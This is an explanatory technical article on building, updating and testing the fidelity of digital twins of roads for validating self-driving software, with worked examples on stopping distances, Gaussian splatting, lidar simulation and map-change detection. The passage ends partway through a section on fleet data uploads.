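# Digital twins for validating self-driving systems: building them from fleet data, keeping them current and testing their fidelity

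## What a digital twin of a road is, and why safety testing uses one

A digital twin of a road is a virtual copy of a real road and its traffic, which its makers keep up to date with data from the original. Companies that develop self-driving vehicles run their driving software inside these copies, where a simulated car can go through a dangerous situation a thousand times without hurting anyone. How much a good result in the simulation proves about the real road depends on how closely the copy matches the original in the ways that matter for the test.

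The software belongs to an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Most such systems work in stages. Perception detects road users and lane markings in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Localisation estimates where the vehicle is, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Some newer designs replace part or all of this chain with a single learned model. The ego vehicle is the one the ADS drives. A company's fleet is all of its vehicles, which record logs of their drives. A log is a time-stamped recording of a real drive, with the sensor data, the vehicle's state and the software's outputs.

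Suppose a log records the ego vehicle approaching a junction on a green light at 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h. A cyclist rides through the red light on the cross street and comes into view when the car is 24 metres from the cyclist's path. The ADS reaches full braking one second after the cyclist appears, by which time the car has travelled 12 metres. The car then slows at 8 metres per second squared, which takes another 9 metres, and stops 3 metres short of the cyclist's path. The developer has since written a new software release and wants to know how it would have performed in the same situation.

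An open-loop test is an inexpensive way to check a new software release against a recorded drive. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the release and note its decisions, but those decisions don't change the scene. Say the new release brakes for a cyclist at a junction half a second later than the old one did. The next camera image still shows the junction from where the old release had put the car, although the new release would have carried it up to 6 metres further. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the simulated vehicle and so change what it senses next. The car then travels the extra distance and hits the cyclist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, cites work in which tests on fixed data and tests with feedback disagreed about which inputs cause failures.

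A closed-loop test needs a virtual junction to supply camera images from positions that no real camera occupied and a road surface for the simulated car to brake on.

### Models, shadows and twins

The term "digital twin" comes from aerospace. In 2012 NASA defined it as a simulation that uses physical models, sensor updates and fleet history to mirror the life of one particular flying vehicle. In *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins*, a 2024 paper from Tallinn University of Technology, Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues distinguish a twin from a computer design drawing. The drawing represents a product as it could be, while the twin represents it as built and in operation, and receives data from the real thing. The team maintains a virtual version of iseAuto, a self-driving shuttle on the university's campus, and keeps it up to date. The virtual shuttle has the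 same sensor layout as the real one and runs in a virtual copy of the test area, where the team tries out new developments before trying them on the real one.

A stricter classification, from manufacturing research, is based on how data move between the original and the copy. In a digital model, no data flow automatically in either direction. If the city repaints the stop line at the junction, the copy keeps the old line until somebody edits it. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the road to the copy, so the copy updates when passing cars record the new line. In a digital twin in the strict sense, data also flow automatically the other way, so a change in the copy changes the original. For a road, that might mean automatically sending corrected maps to the cars or new timings to the traffic lights. Under this definition, a developer whose engineers study simulated failures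 and then write a fix by hand has a shadow at most.

Many products sold as digital twins are single reconstructions from a log. The software rebuilds a junction as it was at the time of the recording and never updates it, so strictly speaking the result is a digital model. Much safety testing still relies on such reconstructions, so the sections below cover them alongside digital shadows and full twins and note which kind each system is. These categories describe how current a copy is, which is separate from how accurate it is. A model that is never updated can still reproduce the recorded scene very well, and constant updates don't guarantee that a twin simulates braking correctly.

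### Why road driving cannot settle the matter

The obvious alternative to a digital twin is to drive on real roads and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

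The derivation is short. If the true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n such miles in a row is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. For a very small F this is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, a tester needs a record so clean that a fleet with rate F would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives Fn = 3.0, and therefore

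n = 3.0 / F = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even a good system could easily fail the test. By the same formula, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. The chance would be about 22% for a fleet twice as safe and about 74% for one ten times as safe. A single death would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

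Stricter questions take far more miles to answer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, would take 11 billion. The fatality rate they started from is still about right. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, although the rate reached 1.38 in 2021.

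Ten years after that calculation, one fleet has nearly covered the distance. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently examined common crashes over about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles, counting only those that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 68% below that of human drivers, though the difference varies widely by city (76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco). Road data can therefore establish quite a lot about frequent events, at least for the places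 and speeds where the fleet has driven.

Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, with Waymo not directly responsible for either. That is about 1.6 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The record is therefore consistent with a fleet several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that the mileage did not yet support conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will need around 2 billion miles.

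Those miles were also driven by many different releases of the software. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, doubts that it makes sense to pool versions 1.0 to 3.0 and compare the total with human driving. Koopman would have companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Taken literally, that would send a developer back to zero several times before reaching 275 million miles, and the public would share the road with each unproven version in the meantime. The milder position is that old miles still count when a change is small, but then someone has to show, with new tests of another kind, that the change has little effect on safety. Victor replied to Zipper that every major update goes through a readiness review that combines real-world testing with simulation.

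### The reality gap

Simulation can produce almost any number of miles, but the formula behind the 275 million threshold assumes that every mile carries the same chance of a death as a mile of real traffic. A simulator meets that condition only as far as it behaves like the road. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) credited Waymo with 5 million miles on public roads and 5 billion in simulation. The simulated total is about eighteen times the threshold, but Waymo's simulator did not produce realistic images at the time, so those miles did not test the perception stage.

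The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can make a test verdict unreliable, and the junction illustrates both.

Suppose the twin has a dry road surface, but the real street is wet and the real car can slow at only 5 metres per second squared. The simulated car stops after 21 metres, 3 metres short of the cyclist's path. The real car needs 26.4 metres and reaches the cyclist at nearly 5 metres per second. The release has passed a test that it would fail on the road, which gives engineers false confidence. Now suppose the surface is right but the twin draws the cyclist too dull against the background, so the software detects the cyclist half a second late. The simulated car needs 27 metres and hits the cyclist, though the real car would have stopped in time.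 This false alarm leads engineers to look for a defect in the car when the defect is in the simulator.

False alarms are easier to catch than false confidence, because engineers investigate failures but have no reason to investigate a pass. False confidence can therefore persist until a real crash exposes it, unless someone runs a paired test, which drives the same release through the same situation in the twin and on the real road.

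A lifelike picture does not rule out either error. Fidelity means how accurately a twin reproduces stated properties of the original. If the maker of a "high-fidelity" twin does not state those properties, the twin could produce excellent images but simulate braking poorly. To keep track, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated.

| Part | What it covers | At the junction |
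|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout and conditions | Stop line, traffic lights, rain |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | The cyclist's path and speed |
| Perception | Sensing, and the observations that reach the ADS | Camera images of the cyclist |
| Localisation | Estimate of the ego vehicle's position and state | Distance to the stop line |
| Actuation | Steering, braking, throttle and vehicle dynamics | Metres the car needs to stop |
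| Control computer | The computer that runs the driving software | Delay between image and brake command |

Planning is missing from the table because it is part of the software under test. The usual industry labels are less detailed than the table, so two tests with the same label can differ in which parts are real. In "software-in-the-loop" testing, the driving software runs against a simulated environment. "Hardware-in-the-loop" testing includes physical hardware such as the car's computer, and in "vehicle-in-the-loop" testing a physical car responds to a partly or wholly virtual scene. For example, a developer might drive a real car on an empty wet track and insert a virtual cyclist into its camera images. This removes the error in braking distance, because the tyres and the water are real, but the error in the cyclist's appearance remains.

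A camera image from a log is real, but replaying it on an office computer does not count as a new drive. An image that a twin generates for a new viewpoint counts as simulated, even if the twin was fitted to thousands of real photographs.

### Finding bugs, comparing releases, supporting a safety case

How large a reality gap a developer can tolerate depends on how the result will be used. Looking for bugs is the least demanding use. Engineers run the software through many variations of the junction, with the cyclist faster, later or half hidden, and examine whatever goes wrong. They can check each failure before acting on it, so false alarms mainly waste time. The twin may also miss some bugs, but nobody has yet claimed that the software is safe. A fairly crude twin can therefore be useful for finding bugs.

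Comparing releases requires more of a twin. Developers rerun old tests on each new version to check that nothing has got worse. This practice is called regression testing, and Fadaie's survey lists it separately from the search for rare situations. The twin must rank two releases correctly, though its predictions for both may still be wrong. In the earlier example, the twin's road has too much grip. Suppose the old release takes 1.0 seconds to reach full braking and a new one takes 0.7. In the twin, the old release stops after 21 metres and the new one after 17.4, so both pass. On the wet street they need 26.4 and 22.8 metres, so the old release hits the cyclist and the new one does not. The twin wrongly passes the old release but still ranks the two correctly, because the extra grip shortens both stops by the same distance. The ranking becomes unreliable when the twin's error affects the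 releases differently. A release that brakes later and harder would gain more from the extra grip than a cautious one, so the twin might rank it first when it would come second on the wet street.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation, uses a safety case to judge whether its software is ready, and reports a formal safety review before deployment on public roads. When a twin supplies evidence for a safety case, its errors can't cancel out as they can in a comparison of two releases, so the margin of each pass must be larger than the error. The twin with too much grip understated the stopping distance by 5.4 metres, so stopping 3 metres short in it didn't show that the real car would stop in time. If the simulated car had stopped 10 metres short, the pass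 would have held despite the error. But the developer can know that only by measuring the error against real braking, on roads as wet as the ones the cars will use. A claim about overall risk also requires knowing how often cyclists run that light, which a single junction cannot show.

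## How a twin is built from recorded drives

Developers build a twin of a street from recorded drives in two ways. The older way is to model the street by hand in a game engine and then add the recorded traffic. The newer way is to use a program that fits a three-dimensional scene directly to the camera images and lidar measurements in the logs. Both start with the same preparation, because raw logs contain errors that would spoil either kind of twin.

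### Preparing the logs and the map

To combine thousands of images into one scene, the builder must know each sensor's pose (its position and orientation) at the moment it recorded each one. Satellite positioning and motion sensors drift. If the estimated heading is off by just half a degree, a wall 30 metres away lands 26 centimetres to one side, and a scene that combines several such frames shows the wall twice, an error called ghosting.

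NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes the remedies used in production. Li Auto corrects the car's path with odometry, the car's own record of its movement, and then adjusts all the cameras as one rigid frame. NVIDIA's program keeps correcting the sensor poses while it fits the scene. Engineers also project the lidar points into the camera images to check that the two sensors agree. They delete lidar points that fell on the ego vehicle, which would otherwise leave debris floating in the scene.

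The next step is to separate moving objects from the static background. Human annotators or detection software draw a 3D box around each car, cyclist, pedestrian or other road user in every frame. Each road user keeps the same identity number from frame to frame, so its boxes form a track.

The builder also needs a lane-level map, with lane centrelines, stop lines and crosswalks in real-world coordinates. The simulated traffic depends on this map, though the camera images don't. In *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, the model that moves other road users takes lanes, speed limits, turn directions and traffic-light states from the map.

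### Building the street by hand

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DriveE2E* how they built digital twins of 15 junctions in Beijing. They imported lane-level maps into RoadRunner, a road-scene editor, and corrected the road structure against satellite and street-level images. They took the surrounding buildings from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and set their appearance to match the real ones. They added the traffic lights and poles by hand, lined everything up in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and exported the result to CARLA, the open-source driving simulator that academic researchers use most.

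Their traffic came from roadside cameras, which filmed the junctions for more than 100 hours. High cameras can see over a van that would block a car's view, so the twin includes road users that no single car could have recorded. Software turned the video into tracks, and the team chose 800 scenarios. Each track received a quality score based partly on whether the road user had obeyed the traffic rules, and the team discarded low-scoring scenarios. A cyclist who rode through a red light would therefore lose points, although safety tests need to include such cyclists.

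*DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger twin, built in CARLA, that covers 6 by 4 kilometres around an 18-kilometre route through city streets, suburbs and highway. It contains over 1,200 hand-made buildings, more than 10,000 traffic signs and over 20,000 other objects. A test car with six cameras, a lidar and positioning accurate to a centimetre drove the route by day, at dusk and at night, and annotators drew about 1.2 million boxes around objects in the recordings.

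Rößle and colleagues' program replays a drive by clearing the scene at every frame and placing a vehicle from CARLA's library at each recorded position, matched as closely as possible in type and size. This reproduces positions almost exactly because it bypasses the simulator's physics. The remaining limitation, they write, is that the vehicles look like the library's models. A second mode lets the other cars react to the ego vehicle.

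Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, has twins built in both ways. It released an open-source twin of the track in December 2024 and added physics-based models of camera, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors in March 2025. By August 2025 a start-up, Parallel Domain, had built a second twin entirely from drive logs. In *Parallel Domain at Mcity*, McGuire (2026), Mcity's managing director, says that teams can check results from the log-based twin directly against runs on the real track, but the article gives no results from such a check.

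Modelling a scene by hand takes a lot of skilled work. Waabi (2022), a self-driving software company, described the process as slow, prohibitively expensive and poor in fidelity. It was promoting its new log-based simulator, but academic developers of log-based methods make the same complaint. But a hand-built model can be reused in many tests. Each of the 15 Beijing junctions is used in about 53 of the 800 scenarios, and adding a scenario requires new tracks but no new buildings.

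### From neural fields to blobs

The log-based route grew out of research on the narrower problem of using photographs of a scene to compute how it would look from a new position. Neural radiance fields, introduced in 2020, do this with a neural network that returns a density and a colour for any point in space and any viewing direction. To draw one pixel, the program follows the ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at many points along it and blends the results. UniSim (2023) and NeuRAD (2024) adapted the idea to driving logs and produced both camera images and lidar data.

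These methods are slow because they spend much of their computing time on samples along each ray. *SplatAD* (2024), from the Swedish company Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology, compared rendering speeds on one public set of driving logs. UniSim drew 11.5 million pixels per second and NeuRAD 9.7 million. A car with six full-HD cameras taking ten images a second produces about 124 million pixels per second, so a simulation with NeuRAD would run about 13 times slower than real time. SplatAD drew 121.5 million, close to real time, because it used Gaussian splatting.

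Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, replaced the network with a long list of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob *i* has four properties:

- a position μ, the three coordinates of its centre;
- a covariance Σ, a 3 × 3 matrix that sets its size, stretch and orientation;
- an opacity *o* between 0 (invisible) and 1 (solid);
- a colour *c*, which can change with the viewing direction so that paintwork can shine from one side.

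The blob's influence at a point **x** is strongest at its centre and fades smoothly outwards:

G(**x**) = exp( −½ (**x** − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − μ) )

The program stores a stretch S and a rotation R and computes Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ from them, which always gives a valid Σ. It can't safely adjust the numbers in Σ one by one, because many combinations don't describe an ellipsoid.

To draw an image, the program flattens every blob onto the image plane. The flattened covariance is Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ, where W converts street coordinates to camera coordinates and J is a linear approximation of the lens projection near the blob. The program then sorts the blobs by distance. At a given pixel, blob *i* covers a share αᵢ of the light, equal to its opacity times the value of its flattened Gaussian there. The pixel's colour C follows from working through the blobs from front to back:

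C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

The Σ sums over blobs, and the product of brackets is the share of light that gets past everything in front of blob *i*. Neural fields blend their samples by the same formula. Rendering with blobs is faster because it uses a limited number of them, whereas the older methods needed many samples per ray.

### One pixel with two blobs

A pixel on the edge of the cyclist's red jacket has a grey wall behind it. The jacket blob has an opacity of 0.8 and a spread of 4 pixels, and its centre lies 3 pixels to the left. Its Gaussian value at the pixel is exp(−½ × (3/4)²) ≈ 0.75, so α₁ = 0.8 × 0.75 ≈ 0.60. The wall blob has an opacity of 0.9 and is centred directly behind the pixel, so α₂ = 0.90. The red, green and blue values, on a scale from 0 to 255, are (200, 30, 30) for the jacket and (120, 120, 120) for the wall.

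The jacket contributes 60% of its colour, or (120, 18, 18). The other 40% of the light gets past the jacket and the wall covers 90% of that, so the wall contributes 36% of its colour, or (43.2, 43.2, 43.2). The pixel's colour is the sum, about (163, 61, 61). The last 4% would come from blobs farther back, which this example leaves out.

Now suppose the real camera recorded (180, 50, 50) at this pixel. The computed colour misses by about 13 on average over the three values. If the program raises α₁ to 0.70, the pixel becomes (172, 53, 53) and the average miss falls to about 5. The fitting procedure makes this kind of correction for every pixel of every recorded image. It works out how each stored number affects the total error and moves all of them a little in the direction that reduces it. Kerbl and colleagues measure the error as

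L = (1 − λ) L₁ + λ L_D-SSIM, with λ = 0.2

where L₁ is the average absolute difference in colour and L_D-SSIM compares the structure of small patches, which penalises blur.

The program usually repeats the correction about 30,000 times. Every 100 rounds it deletes blobs that have become almost transparent, copies small blobs in areas that lack detail and splits large ones in two. A finished scene in the 2023 experiments held one to five million blobs and took 35 to 45 minutes to fit. The neural field with the best image quality at the time needed 48 hours on the same hardware.

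One weakness of this procedure is that a single image isn't enough to tell which correction is right. In the two-blob example, the program could have corrected the pixel by making the jacket redder, moving the blob or darkening the wall. Images from other angles can resolve this, but a car that passes through a junction once records most things from a narrow range of angles. Kerbl and colleagues report that the procedure can get a blob's basic colour completely wrong when some viewing angles are missing. They reduce the problem by fitting the basic colour first and then letting it vary with viewing direction.

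### How a recorded car becomes a movable object

The original method assumed a scene in which nothing moves. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Street Gaussians*, extended it to traffic by giving each vehicle its own set of blobs. They store a car's blobs in coordinates attached to the car, and the track supplies the car's rotation R_t and position T_t at each time *t*. A blob's place in the street is then

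μ_street = R_t μ_car + T_t

For example, suppose a tail-light blob sits 2.2 metres behind the car's centre, 0.7 metres to its left and 0.8 metres up. At some moment the car's centre is 50 metres east and 10 metres north of the junction, and the car faces north. The tail light is then at 49.3 metres east, 7.8 metres north and 0.8 metres up. To shift the car 3 metres back, an engineer changes T_t, and all the car's blobs move with it. To remove the car, the engineer leaves out its blobs.

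The tracks come from imperfect detection software, and a wrong position blurs the car in the image. Yan and colleagues therefore let the fitting procedure adjust each tracked position and heading along with the blobs. They place the first blobs at the lidar points inside the car's box, and they use a separate image for the sky because it is too far away to model with blobs.

A rigid set of blobs suits a car better than a walking person. OmniRe, also from 2024, attaches the blobs of pedestrians and cyclists to an adjustable model of the human body, so arms and legs can bend. Dividing a scene into layers had become standard by 2026. NVIDIA's production system has layers for the background, the road surface, rigid vehicles and pedestrians, with a separate image for the sky. It keeps the road's blobs thin and level, because a bumpy road surface looks wrong as soon as the simulated car leaves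 the recorded lane.

Traffic lights also need special treatment, because a blob with one fixed colour would blend the red and green phases. NVIDIA therefore lets the colours of signal lamps change abruptly at particular times in the log. A test can outlast the log, for instance when the new release brakes for the cyclist and arrives later than the recorded car did. In that case, NVIDIA advises holding the clock at a valid moment and setting the positions of moving objects explicitly. Holding the clock also freezes the traffic light.

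Moving a car in the twin can expose parts of it that the log never showed. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete vehicle from a single logged view, and NVIDIA has a similar tool. The generated car is plausible from all sides, but a model has invented the sides the camera missed. The same problem arises with the background a car was hiding. If an engineer deletes a parked van, the kerb behind it appears correctly only if some other frame recorded that kerb.

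### Simulating lidar

For each laser pulse, a lidar records whether the pulse came back, how far it travelled, and how strong the return was. The early Gaussian methods for streets could draw only camera images. SplatAD was the first to produce both camera and lidar data from one set of Gaussian blobs. It treats each lidar beam like a pixel, describes every blob by its direction and distance from the sensor, and works through the blobs along the beam from front to back.

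Distance is harder to compute than colour. Suppose a beam meets the same two blobs, with the jacket 20 metres away and the wall 40 metres away. Their weights are 0.60 and 0.36, so the weighted average distance is (0.60 × 20 + 0.36 × 40) / 0.96 = 27.5 metres. This puts the lidar point in empty air between the cyclist and the wall. SplatAD instead uses the median, which is the distance of the first blob at which more than half of the beam has been absorbed, in this case 20 metres. *Apollo World* normally uses the average and switches to the median when the two differ by more than half a metre.

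Roads cause a different error, because the beams hit them at a very shallow angle. If a lidar is 1.8 metres above the ground and the fitted road is 5 centimetres too high, a beam that should meet the road 30 metres ahead meets it about 83 centimetres too early. Baidu's engineers counter this by penalising road blobs that grow too thick. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test environment from Tongji University in Shanghai, computes where the beam crosses the flat surface that the local blobs form, instead of averaging the distances to their centres.

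To model the strength of the return, each blob carries a few numbers besides its colour. The program blends these along the beam, and a small neural network converts the result into a signal strength and a probability that nothing comes back. The fitting procedure compares both with the log, where missing returns are as informative as the others. On a wet road, for example, standing water reflects many beams away from the sensor, so they produce no return. During a test, NVIDIA's system by default drops any beam whose probability of no return exceeds 50%.

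The lidar also moves while it scans. A full turn often takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 12 metres per second travels 1.2 metres, so SplatAD corrects every beam for the time at which the sensor fired it. An inserted object has no recorded lidar data because no laser ever hit it. Li and colleagues give such an object the median lidar properties of the recorded road users, so a new cyclist in a reflective vest returns about as much light as an average cyclist.

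### Adding a vehicle and exporting the scene

The scene still needs a car that obeys physics. In AETHER, the software under test sends a planned path, and a controller turns it into steering and acceleration for a simplified vehicle. The car's body then tilts on a simulated suspension, which affects the test because the cameras move with the body.

The simulated car's wheels need a surface to stand on, but Li and colleagues found that ground heights taken from blob centres were wrong by 0.3 to 1.9 metres, depending on the method. They instead calculate the surface from rendered distances and align it with the height at which the real car's wheels touched the road. Their surface is off by about 5 centimetres in the lane the car drove and 15 centimetres elsewhere.

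NVIDIA and Li Auto argue in their report that a highly accurate vehicle model is rarely the main constraint when testing driving software, and that a predictable controller matters more. Li Auto requires its simulated car to stay within 0.2 metres of the planned path sideways and 0.5 metres lengthways. That tolerance covers only how well the simulated car follows its plan, which a real car on a wet road may be unable to follow. The 5.4-metre error from the dry road in the junction example is more than ten times the lengthways tolerance. Cameras and lidar do not measure grip, and the log contains evidence of it only if the recorded car braked or turned hard, so somebody has to choose a value or measure it separately.

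The last step packages everything so that driving software can connect to it. An AETHER scene holds the fitted blobs, the sensor positions and lens data, the car's recorded path, other road users' tracks, the lane-level map and the ground surface. Every quarter of a second, the simulator sends the driving software new camera images, the vehicle's state, a navigation command and, if needed, a lidar sweep. The software returns its plan, and the simulator moves the car and the other road users. The driving software runs unmodified, which is necessary for the result to apply to the version released on the road.

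### What each route costs and allows

| | Modelled by hand | Fitted to logs |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Modellers' time, once per place | Computing time, for every recorded scene |
| Easy to change | Weather, daylight, sensor positions, any vehicle in the library | Position or presence of a recorded car |
| Hard to change | Giving a vehicle the exact look of the recorded one | Weather, lighting, views far from the recorded route |
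| Surfaces no sensor saw | Modeller's guess | Blur, holes or a generated guess |

In the strict sense the *DriveE2E* junctions are digital models, like scenes fitted to a single log.

Fitting is now fast enough to use on a large scale. NVIDIA's system fits a scene in about 18 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The company says it builds 4,000 scenes a day, which at that speed would take about 50 such processors running around the clock. NVIDIA's newer *Instant NuRec* skips the fitting and uses a network already trained on many scenes to produce the blobs for a 10-to-20-second recording in about 1.5 seconds.

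The methods from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly components of larger systems. Reconstructed streets have become the usual setting for academic tests. For example, *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, uses three closed-loop benchmarks that all render real scenes rebuilt from logs. *Apollo World* and NVIDIA's system both use a refinement of Gaussian splatting that passes seven sample points per Gaussian through the exact lens model. This handles fisheye cameras better than the linear approximation in the 2023 formula.

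Some developers combine a simulated world that can be edited by hand with images reconstructed from recorded drives. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded street in CARLA and replaces the simulator's camera images with ones from Gaussian splatting. The car drives through the CARLA street, while the software under test receives images that resemble the recording.

A third approach uses generative video models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) needs no reconstruction. It starts from one camera frame and a simple drawing of the lanes and road users, then generates the remaining images as the car drives. *Apollo World* can also work this way, which lets it simulate routes that no fleet car has driven. To recreate a particular place, it gives the generator images of the fitted blobs. Li and colleagues object that purely generative simulators lack an explicit 3D structure, so objects can change shape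 between frames or appear from nowhere. Engineers also learn little about any particular junction from a test on a street invented from a layout.

### Surfaces that no sensor saw

Suppose a parked van at the corner hid the cyclist until the last moment. The new release drives half a metre farther to the left than the old one, which gives it a view past the van that the recorded car never had. The moment the cyclist comes into view now depends on the shape of the van's far side and on whatever stood behind it, and the log contains neither. A hand modeller would insert a similar van from the library, a fitting program would leave a blur or a hole, and a generative model would fill the gap with something likely. All three can shift the moment of detection, and at 12 metres per second each tenth of a second of delay uses up 1.2 of the 3 metres the car had to spare.

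More drives through the same place reduce the unseen area. When several logs cover the same stretch of road, *Apollo World* can fit a single scene to all of them and allow for the different light on each drive. This helps with the buildings and the kerb but not with the van, which may have driven off before the next fleet car came past.

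## How a twin is kept in step with the road

A twin of a junction starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, and some parts do so faster than others. The positions of cars and cyclists are wrong within a fraction of a second. Lane lines, crosswalks and signs change over days to months. Driving habits change over months, as do the sensors and software of the fleet that supplies the logs.

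Which parts of a twin must be current depends on the test. The twin needs live positions only when a real car is connected to it while driving. A developer who replays a log recorded at a junction in March needs the junction as it was then. To find out how a new release would handle that junction today, the developer needs its current layout and traffic.

### Live positions

Quan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation*, connect a real car to a virtual copy of its test site. They run CARLA together with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. A "shadow vehicle" in CARLA copies the real car's movements, which it receives by radio, so virtual cars can cut in front of it without endangering anyone. Steering and braking commands travel back to the real car over the same link, which makes this a digital twin in the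 strict sense.

Ten times a second, the car sends its position, heading, speed and turn rate to a roadside receiver connected to the simulator. Each transfer takes 10 to 45 milliseconds, so just before a new packet arrives, the newest data can be 145 milliseconds old (100 between packets plus 45 in transit). The simulated car would then trail the real one by the distance the real car covers in that time, which is 1.7 metres at 12 metres per second and 4.4 metres at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second.

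Quan and colleagues remove most of this lag by prediction. They assume that the car keeps its last reported speed v and turn rate ω, and they move the shadow forward by the age of the data, Δt, plus a small margin for leftover delays. If the last packet gave position (x, y) and heading θ, the predicted position is

x′ = x + (v/ω) (sin(θ + ωΔt) − sin θ)

y′ = y − (v/ω) (cos(θ + ωΔt) − cos θ)

On a straight road, this moves the shadow vΔt metres ahead. The prediction goes wrong when the car starts a new manoeuvre. If the car starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just after sending a packet, the shadow ends up ½ × 8 × 0.145² ≈ 0.08 metres ahead of it. This error is small, but it grows with the square of the delay.

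At eight moments during a drive, the team found that the shadow was between 0.8 and 3.6 centimetres from the real car. The team doesn't report the car's speed. It converted the real position into simulator coordinates with the same formula that places the shadow, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in that formula. It also matched the timestamps before comparing, which may have removed some of the lag. The team left tests of lost packets, irregular delays and emergency braking to future work.

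Remote drivers can join a test through a cloud server, which raises the total delay to between 100 and 300 milliseconds. If the simulators themselves run in the cloud, the delay is 400 to 1,000 milliseconds. With data one second old, the same hard braking produces an error of 4 metres, which is more than the 3 metres the car had to spare when it stopped in the cyclist example.

Replaying a log is easier because the software can wait until all the records have arrived. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a twin that stores each record with its timestamp and rebuilds one consistent scene before every replay. It does this because vehicle signals, traffic-light states, roadside observations and map data arrive at different rates. Without this step, a light's change to green might reach the twin a second late,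 and a car that crossed the stop line half a second after the change would seem to have crossed on red. Liu reports no measured delay or position error, so how well the procedure works in practice is unknown.

### How passing cars detect a change

A car can detect a change in the road by comparing its sensor data with its onboard map. Waymo (2020) says its cars do this as they drive, reroute if necessary, and share the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time.

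*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) provides the best public measurements of how well such a comparison works. Its dataset contains 1,043 recordings, each about 54 seconds long, from self-driving cars in six North American cities. More than 200 show a place where lanes or crosswalks had changed since the map was made, and three separate panels reviewed every change.

Lambert and Hays's program draws the stored map as it would look from the car's front camera. A neural network takes this drawing, the real camera image and a version of the image with road markings labelled, and predicts whether the map still matches the road. Real changes are too rare to train on, so they trained the network on correct maps that they had altered, for example by deleting a crosswalk or changing the colour of a line.

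The best version was right about 84% of the time on altered maps, averaged over changed and unchanged places, but only 73% of the time on real changes, where guessing would score 50%. A control experiment helps to explain the drop. A network given only the map, with no camera image, also scored 84% on the altered maps but only 54% on real changes. It had learned to spot unnatural edits, such as lopsided crosswalks. Tests on altered maps can therefore make a detector look much better than it is.

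The best version of the network flagged 72% of the changed places and wrongly flagged 26% of the unchanged ones. Lambert and Hays estimate that only about one in 18,000 of the 30-by-30-metre map tiles that a car drives through has changed. In a million tiles, the network would flag about 40 of the 55 that had changed and about 260,000 that had not, so only about one alarm in 6,500 would be real. This calculation is rough because the test measured accuracy per image, not per tile, but it shows why one car's report can't justify editing a map.

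A later test on the same dataset produced no better results. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, only on added and deleted crosswalks. The system detected 49% of the changes and correctly recognized 66% of the unchanged places as unchanged. The mean of the two rates was 57%, compared with 54% for the original method in the same test. A company with a large private dataset may do better, but outsiders can't check that.

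### What the cars upload

One report is weak evidence, so the map's owner needs many, and the size of each upload matters. The six-camera car in the previous section records about 124 million pixels per second. At three bytes per pixel and a speed of 12 metres per second, that is about 31 gigabytes per kilometre before compression.

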